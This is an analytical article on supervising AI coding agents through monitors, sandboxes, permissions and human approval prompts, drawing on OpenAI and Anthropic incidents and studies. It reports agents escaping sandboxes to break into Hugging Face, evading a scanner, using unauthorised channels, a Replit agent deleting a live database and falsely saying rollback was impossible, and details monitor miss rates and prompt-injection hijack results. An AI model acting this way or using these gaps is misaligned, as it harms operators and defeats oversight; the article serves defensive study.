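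This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI did not report a catch rate or the number of situations. It drew the test from known failures and had used observed failures to develop its evaluations, so the replay provides little evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. The company also notes that the model does not always repeat its original action in a replay, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect.

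The misses also leave some doubt about the severity grades. In one, the model tried without good reason to connect to other machines belonging to its user and to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, and if that contributed to the miss's low grade, the grade partly reflects luck.

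By September OpenAI was preparing a similar monitor for the public release of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue. When another company's software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI expects the monitor to stop some legitimate work by mistake, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

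### Reading the reasoning

The model that evaded the scanner wrote down what it was doing, which is the best argument for monitoring the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. A command to list the files on another machine may be routine or may be the start of a theft, and the reasoning can show which. Monitoring the reasoning works only if the text reflects what the model is really doing, and Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor this way (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

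OpenAI's monitors search an AI system's reasoning and actions together for misbehaviour, including deception, cheating on tasks, data theft, sabotage, destructive actions and attempts to get around safeguards. They can only find misbehaviour in the work they check, and much of OpenAI's work went unchecked before July 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, says that the earlier monitoring concentrated on internal use of the most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs. It did not cover all training runs and other work in which models used tools. The technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a narrower focus on internal coding rather than research. On either account, the company had put its monitors where it thought the risk was highest, but the agents broke out during evaluations, outside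 those areas.

OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Its system card for Astra, the safety document released with the model, describes this as universal monitoring of full trajectories, including the chain of thought.

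Reading that much text with a powerful model would be expensive, so OpenAI uses cheaper checks to decide what gets a closer look. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out the layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises how they work:

- Activation probes, which are small classifiers, examine patterns in the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a concern. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
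- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent gathers context. It can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the earlier transcripts, and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.

Another automated investigation may follow before human responders take over. OpenAI also divides the investigating agents by purpose. Security investigators look for events that may require someone to step in, such as an agent leaving its sandbox.

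OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. A single harmful session that the probes miss has only about a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. But if the probes missed a thousand such sessions, the reviewer would receive about fifty of them, enough for OpenAI to discover that the probes had a problem. By contrast, nobody usually rechecks the commands that an operator approves at a prompt.

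The reviewer checks frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex work directly, without the probes. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. That is a considerable expense for a company training frontier models, but a tiny fraction of what it would cost to pay people to read the same material.

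Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through the expanded system, which raised an alert before the point where the agents had breached the company. As with auto-review, this test used an incident that OpenAI's engineers had already studied in detail. Still, the result suggests that the missing coverage mattered more than any inability of monitors to recognise what was happening.

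### False alarms when danger is rare

When a monitor reads every action and almost all of them are harmless, even a low false alarm rate can produce so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to find. Anthropic's March 2026 figures for auto mode show the size of the problem.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags. With both stages running, auto mode had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and a miss rate of 17% on real overeager actions.

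Suppose that agents take 1,000,000 actions and that 10 of them are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier catches about 8 of the 10. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,990 harmless actions, or about 4,000. Only about 1 flag in 500 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are real is:

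*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The same calculation shows what the second stage of the classifier contributes:

| Per million actions, 10 of them dangerous | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions caught | about 9 | about 8 |
| False alarms | about 85,000 | about 4,000 |
| Flags for each real one | about 9,100 | about 480 |

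The second stage removes about 81,000 false alarms and lets through roughly one more dangerous action. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because auto mode has to be usable, but a company guarding something irreplaceable might not accept it.

The figure of 10 in a million is invented for illustration. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, about 1 flag in 6 would be correct. The miss rate is also uncertain, because it rests on 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

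The operator of a coding agent would not see 4,000 alerts either. Most blocks in auto mode never reach a person, because the agent receives the refusal and tries something else. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if they occurred at random. They probably cluster, since an agent whose command is wrongly blocked may well try a similar one, but the operator would still see only a small fraction of them.

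A drawback of interrupting people so rarely is that nobody learns whether a particular block was justified. Gusto found that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May included a block, and Anthropic regards this as evidence that auto mode is useful. It may be, but at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions under review has a 10% chance of at least one block. Someone would have to examine a sample of Gusto's blocks to find out how many prevented any harm.

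The arithmetic matters more when a person has to review every flag, as might happen in a laboratory's security team. At five minutes each, reviewing 4,000 flags would take about 330 hours. That is still far less time than it would take to read a million actions, and a flagged action is about 200 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. But a reviewer who sees 500 flags for each dangerous action faces the same temptation as an operator who sees only harmless approval prompts.

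Grading alerts by severity reduces the number a person has to examine. OpenAI's monitors notify staff of concerning activity, but only the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. Suppose a second review kept just 2% of the 4,000 false alarms as possibly severe, together with 7 of the 8 real ones. A person would then receive 87 alerts, of which about 1 in 12 was real, and could examine them in just over seven hours. They would not be alerted to the eighth dangerous action, because the review graded it as minor. Severity is also hard to judge early, since an agent may do no damage when it first explores a network it shouldn't be on.

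Judging whole trajectories also reduces the load, by producing fewer verdicts. If the million actions belong to 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and false alarms fall at random, a classifier that judges every action would block something harmless in about a third of the sessions. A trajectory monitor that wrongly flagged 0.4% of sessions would raise 40 false alarms, few enough for a person to investigate properly. The 0.4% rate is an assumption, and a long session may well be harder to judge than a single command.

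A trajectory also gives a monitor several chances to detect the same problem. If an agent takes three dangerous steps and a classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, it misses all three only about once in 200 cases. Real misses are unlikely to be so independent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. A classifier that makes this mistake at the first step will probably make it again at the next two.

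The main drawback of judging trajectories is delay. Auto mode reviews a command before it runs, so it can prevent the harm entirely. A monitor that reads a session at the end of each turn has much better evidence about what the agent is trying to do, but by then the agent has already acted. How much harm the alert can still prevent depends on how much the agent could access.

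## The case for restricting the system before relying on supervision

Operators approve scripts they haven't opened, and classifiers treat vague requests as permission. The case for restriction is that these mistakes do less damage when the agent has limited access.

Suppose again that 10 in a million actions are dangerous and that a monitor misses 17% of them, so on average 1.7 per million get through. If each takes 40 hours to repair, the total is 68 hours. If restrictions cut each repair to one hour, the total falls to 1.7 hours. To match that with an unrestricted agent, the monitor would need a miss rate of about 0.4%. These repair times are invented, but reducing the damage fortyfold is often easier than reducing the miss rate by the same factor.

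A restriction also works without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete records, any deletion it attempts will fail, whether the agent is confused, overeager or deceptive.

### What each restriction protects against

Most restrictions apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current task requires. For example, operators could give a coding agent a separate account that can edit only one project folder and can read the customer database but not change it. This makes habitual approval less dangerous. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may also approve one that deletes customer records, but the account's permissions will block it.

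Isolated machines help when nobody has read the program that is about to run. In the test-repair example, the agent could work in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that holds a copy of the project and no passwords. The malicious script would still run, but it could damage only the copy. Containers are a lighter form of isolation, but they share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there can expose the host. Virtual machines are generally harder to escape, though agents have escaped them.

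Even in a virtual machine, the script could send the project's files to an outside address, and the transcript might not show it. A network limit can block the connection whether or not anyone sees the attempt. Engineers need to enforce that limit outside the sandbox, such as with a firewall on another machine, because an agent that gains administrator rights inside the sandbox can change any setting there.

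Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leak that is noticed late. If an access key expires after 15 minutes, it is already useless to a thief when a reviewer finds it in a transcript the next morning. A key that lasts a year stays dangerous until somebody cancels it. Expiry doesn't stop an agent from using the key immediately, so the key's permissions should also be narrow.

Companies also separate test systems, where programmers try out changes, from production systems, which customers use. If the two have different data and credentials, an agent that ignores an instruction during testing can damage only test data. A small mistake can undo this separation. In July 2026 Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI, reported a problem with a hacking exercise in which it had told the models they had no internet access. OpenAI says a misconfiguration had connected the test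 environment to the internet, and the name of the exercise's fictional target matched a real domain.

Finally, snapshots, which are saved copies of a system at a particular moment, reduce the harm from discovering a mistake late. With hourly snapshots, an operator who discovers a deletion can restore the system to a state at most an hour older than the mistake, although people may have to redo work done since that snapshot. The agent must not have permission to delete the snapshots. Snapshots can't recall an email or retrieve a stolen file, so an operator who relies on them still needs network limits.

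### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

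Lemkin had declared a freeze on code changes, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) says he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Screenshots described by SFist (2025) refer to a further instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them. So Lemkin had asked for the kind of human approval that supporters of approval prompts recommend, but he did so in text addressed to the model, and the agent could still run a destructive command on the live database.

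Separate development and production databases would have prevented the loss, because the same command would have erased only test data. After the incident, Replit began separating them automatically. An account that could read production data but not delete it would also have prevented the loss. An approval prompt enforced by the harness might have stopped the deletion too, if Lemkin had read and understood it.

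Masad also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without putting their code at risk. This is a simple use of least privilege, since an agent that is only planning does not need to change anything.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known then what he knew now. Snapshots are therefore much more useful when operators know how to restore them without asking the agent that caused the damage.

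Some risk remains after separation, because an application is useful only in production, and a person or an agent needs permission to change the live system to move it there. But that dangerous permission is needed at one predictable moment instead of throughout the work, so the operator has a better chance of paying attention.

### A way out of the sandbox

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under much tighter restrictions than Lemkin's. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they got out through a shared internal service.

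The break-in is strong evidence against trusting a single boundary. Days before it, OpenAI had restricted the service after earlier misuse and withdrawn a credential that many evaluations shared. But the sandboxes still depended on the same service, and the agents found another weakness.

OpenAI's subsequent changes were meant to limit the damage when one part fails. High-risk or untrusted code written by models must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Its network access is isolated separately at the sandbox and in the wider computing cluster, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can reach, and it removed the service involved in the incident from this research environment. In its August announcement, OpenAI said breaking into one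 workload or supporting service should not by itself be enough to reach the internet.

The company also regularly uses its own models to attack these defences, because engineers keep changing the systems and may open a gap without realising it.

### Why independence matters

Suppose that each of two layers has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that an agent can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers have one is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But suppose that a tenth of the failures have a cause that defeats both layers at once, such as a shared password or a faulty settings file. If *p* is the chance that one layer fails and *b* is the share of failures with a common cause, then:

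chance that both fail ≈ *bp* + [(1 − *b*)*p*]²

With these numbers, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. The shared cause makes a complete failure almost eleven times as likely.

A third layer with the same weakness would reduce the risk by only about 7%, since the shared cause would defeat it too. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would reduce the risk by about 45%, even with two layers. The inputs are made up, and real flaws can't be treated as random, because persistent agents may find whatever weakness exists. But the calculation shows why giving two controls different passwords, software and administrators matters more than having many controls.

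Common causes are hard to remove in practice. After the July incident, OpenAI cut many of the connections that agents might use to reach the internet, but kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. It then ran a red-team exercise, in which AI agents attacked the training environment to find weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all the remaining services, each giving limited internet access. Restriction and supervision can therefore conflict, because staff need measurements and logs to supervise a run, and the connections that carry them can also give agents access to the internet.

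On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured network service. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged the activity in under 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to halt the run. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers. The incident is a good argument for having both restrictions and monitoring, since the monitor detected access that the restrictions had failed to prevent.

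OpenAI paused frontier training after this lapse and resumed it on 1 October. According to the company's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the red-team agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to use or would set off an alarm. The agents also found ways out of virtual machines and hidden ways to communicate. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes.

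By November, OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It also says that OpenAI depends heavily on containment during training because the company can't yet count on the models' alignment (their tendency to act as people intend) to prevent harm.

### What restriction costs

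An agent with no tools is safe but nearly useless. OpenAI's earlier sandboxes offered a command line, a browser and a way to install software because some research tasks needed them. When the company decided to train frontier models without live internet access, it had to build a substitute. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can practise browsing without visiting real sites. OpenAI has not said what improvements would justify giving agents wider access again.

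Building such an environment is expensive. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. Before the company cut off live access, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer explained that training requires many different resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting data centres completely would in effect require research teams to move into them, and doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's offline world is a compromise that keeps the connections needed to run and monitor experiments.

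Restrictions can also create pressure to get around them. OpenAI found that the models involved in the July incident probed their surroundings particularly often when expected tools or internet access were missing. In May, for example, the company unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and the agent kept looking for another way to get them. Difficult evaluation tasks seem to have had a similar effect. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other through an unauthorised channel. Researchers therefore need to check that an agent can finish its task within the limits they set, or reward it for reporting that it can't.

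Tests of dangerous capabilities pose a harder problem, because OpenAI runs them without the software that normally blocks risky requests. In July it had also left out the instructions and harness used in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring both cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. Removing them may be necessary for a realistic measurement, but containment then depends much more on the sandbox. Evaluators who switch off other safeguards therefore need stronger containment than a product would.

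Agents are also hardest to restrict where they are most useful. When using models internally, OpenAI employees can give them wider internet access and let them use workplace messages, code and internal infrastructure. An agent that repairs a production system needs some access to that system. The operator can narrow the agent's permissions, limit how long they last and prepare a way to undo its changes, but a real risk remains, so people or monitors still need to watch for harmful actions.

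### Arguing for safety before training

Since every control can fail, a company also needs a way to decide whether its controls are good enough together. OpenAI proposes using a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI proposes making the argument earlier, before a frontier model goes through further reinforcement learning.

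In July, an internal model caused harm without ever being released. A safety review held only before release would have come too late.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument that a developer could make, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe and that control measures are strong enough to prevent one. As models become better at finding security flaws, the first argument becomes harder to defend, and developers have to show that their controls would hold against a capable agent.

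OpenAI published its initial guidelines on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

- Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating or attacking their environment. Staff and AI agents should check the training tasks, and developers should set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training must stop.
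- For containment, developers should use versions of the model from the current training run to attack the sandboxes, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could touch.
- Monitoring should detect as many unwanted actions as possible, alert someone on call and automatically pause the affected run before it leads to harm.

A safety case would have to show how these parts support one another. Suppose a company argues that its model rarely tries to leave the sandbox, that the sandbox would stop it if it did, and that a monitor would catch it if it got out. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the evidence for the first claim may be worthless. If the model can disable the monitor after escaping, the third claim may fail with the second. Someone therefore has to look for causes that could defeat several safeguards at once, because a list of safeguards doesn't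 answer these objections.

The guidelines also cover who makes the decision. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI includes written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would also like the board and technical staff to have a say. He considers the proposal a large improvement but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants companies to treat an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, because a strong sandbox could otherwise make a badly behaved model look safe.

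Some of this was already in use. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company was writing safety cases before reinforcement learning runs it expected to raise capabilities meaningfully. OpenAI later made intensive red-teaming part of the safety cases. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, and OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star".

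A company also has an obvious conflict of interest when it writes and approves the argument for continuing its own work. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the assessors lack the employee-level access Altman had promised. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that all developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this and what role governments would have.

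## Do people and monitors catch a dangerous action they are shown?

When restrictions still allow a harmful action, a reviewer has to recognise it before it runs. In tests published in 2026, human and software reviewers missed from 7% to 86% of the actions they should have stopped. These actions ranged from plainly destructive commands to ones that were wrong only because they didn't match what the user had meant.

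### Why watching is hard for people

Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms long before anyone supervised an AI agent. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person watches for trouble. Bainbridge cites earlier experiments on attention to argue that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. People therefore can't monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then someone must notice when the alarm fails, and operators don't check equipment carefully after it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

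Companies usually install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check it. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, the person can't follow its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. Developers face a similar problem when they give an agent work in a language they barely know and then have to approve its commands.

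People who only watch also lose the knowledge they need to step in. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act quickly without that preparation has very little information to base a decision on. A developer who returns to a terminal after 40 minutes and finds a prompt waiting has the same problem.

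Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this loss of awareness with a navigation task partly automated by an expert system (a program that gives specialist advice). When the expert system failed, slow decisions were associated with a poor grasp of the situation. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is that people process information passively when they watch a machine decide, and so take in less than when they make the decisions themselves. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept. This gives some support to having developers work out a plan with the agent, because they then have to think about the task before any command appears.

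Complacency means checking an automated system too little. In a review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An operator with seven terminals open is in this situation, and so is a developer who writes code while an agent works in another window.

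These findings suggest that operators will do worst when danger is rare, the session is long and they have other work to do. We can't tell from them how much worse, and an approval prompt is different from a dial on a wall. The prompt interrupts operators and requires an answer, so they can't miss it by looking away, but they can still answer it without reading it.

### One dangerous command in each session

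Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command shown in a permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

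The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the classifier approved it, they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is just over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the tester alone.

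Testers blocked only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked 13.6%, or about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. For comparison, Claude Code users reject 3% of all permission requests. The two groups are different, but a reviewer who rejected 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of all requests would barely be distinguishing dangerous commands from the rest.

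Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than following anyone through a session. The decline may be due to fatigue or habit, which is the obvious explanation and the one Bainbridge would have predicted. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. That second explanation would be ruled out if the vendor chose at random when to show the command and gave everyone equally long sessions, but it is unclear from Anthropic's article whether it did.

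### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and it published the result in an article announcing that the product would become the default. It would therefore be good for someone else to repeat the experiment, but Anthropic's interest in the result doesn't justify dismissing a 75-point gap, which is far too large to be due to chance.

A more serious limitation is that the testers were not working on their own code. They had no customers to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in an environment built for a study. Someone who approves a command that wipes a disposable machine hasn't necessarily misjudged it. But the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which should have made at least some of them more careful than usual.

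The testers were also working with unfamiliar code, whereas the main argument for asking people is that they know the project. They didn't need that knowledge to recognize a clearly dangerous command, and the experiment shows that people are poor at noticing such commands in somebody else's project. It leaves open whether they are good at noticing subtler dangers in a project of their own.

The choice of commands probably helped the classifier too, since a destructive command inserted into an ordinary coding task will usually have nothing to do with the user's request. The published results also omit how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have had a 100% catch rate. Auto mode probably didn't get its higher catch rate this way, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test, but the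 catch rates alone don't rule it out.

### Real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. Between May and June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because harm a user requests is a different problem from harm an agent causes by itself.

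Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real work and real consequences, but users chose their own mode. Developers who work on live systems may prefer manual approval, as Anthropic advises, because mistakes there can do serious damage. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if they reviewed every command well. On the other hand, people may use auto mode for long, difficult tasks, where an agent has more chances to go wrong. The figures would then understate how well the classifier works.

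Anthropic's percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose its safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 of the 1,000 flagged manual sessions would contain serious harm, compared with 72 of the 3,000 flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse. These flagging rates are invented, and the real ones may be similar, but the conclusion depends on them.

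Under manual approval, a command can also run without anyone seeing it first. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules for programming languages that Anthropic considers nearly as broad. The share with an allow rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Among users overall, 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the harness to stop prompting them about shell commands. Some of the serious harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that ran without a prompt, whereas auto mode does not apply such broad rules. Comparing harm in the two modes is still fair for someone choosing between them as people actually use them, but it is weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do see.

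### What developers say about their own reviewing

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who often did this was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for connecting to the internet or outside tools, at 36%. Developers therefore seem to pay more attention to some risks than to others.

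The survey found little evidence that developers who review code carefully are also more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% (64 of 105) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% (65 of 97) of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers can read code when the work is finished and fix mistakes in it later. To review an action, they have to predict what a command is about to do, usually in the middle of something else, and some of its effects will never appear in the code.

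Developers who read diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to carelessly approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Perhaps developers would also review commands better if the harness showed them what each command would change.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who rely heavily on agents may hear more stories and answer more prompts, in ways that the survey's questions didn't capture, so the association doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. Developers working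 on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types.

All of this is self-reported, and approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible. Wu and colleagues treat such approvals as a habit, not an error. They say the idea that developers review less closely as requests pile up in a session is untested, but Anthropic's experiment supports it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners that scrutiny varies with time pressure, trust in the agent and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to read repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

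### People who get an alert and approve anyway

A monitor that alerts a person helps only if the person then decides well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

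Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action, and they blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another 44 reviewed only the actions that a model passed to them. The model let 8 actions run and passed on 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. These participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreach and approved the rest.

Participants with a reviewing model were no stricter than those without one, even though they saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. This is a mild test of whether people would read prompts properly if they saw fewer, because 18 prompts is not many and the number fell by less than half. The prompts also looked the same in both groups. They showed what the assistant wanted to do but not why a reviewer might object, and an alert that explained the concern could work better.

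The remaining 35 participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreach. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision. When the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing useful, 23 of the 35 chose "ask". The difference between this group and people who judged every action was statistically reliable, but Yan could not determine why the rule-writers approved so much. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

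Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers, even though they were not professionals. They read descriptions in plain English, and more than a third of what they saw was overreach, so they had little time to get used to harmless prompts. But overreach isn't always dangerous. Thirty of the 34 people who judged every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many would probably have welcomed the call. Without that action, their blocking rate rises from about 60% to 68%, or from 54% to 60% with a reviewing model. The participants were also judging one scripted day, and the money and messages weren't theirs.

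### Why the miss rates differ so much

Results for monitors vary almost as widely. In a two-week trial reported by Anthropic, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier being tested, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

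The result on the unseen attacks matters more because it suggests that the classifier improved in general rather than just learning Apollo's examples. If the classifier had started with a 12% miss rate on those attacks alone, the changes would have lowered that rate to roughly 8%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

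In a test commissioned by Anthropic, another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with instructions hidden in what they read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence that auto mode stops attacks, because the models resisted almost every attempt without it. With permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% succeeded. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about monitoring. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, so the reviewer prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version of auto-review.

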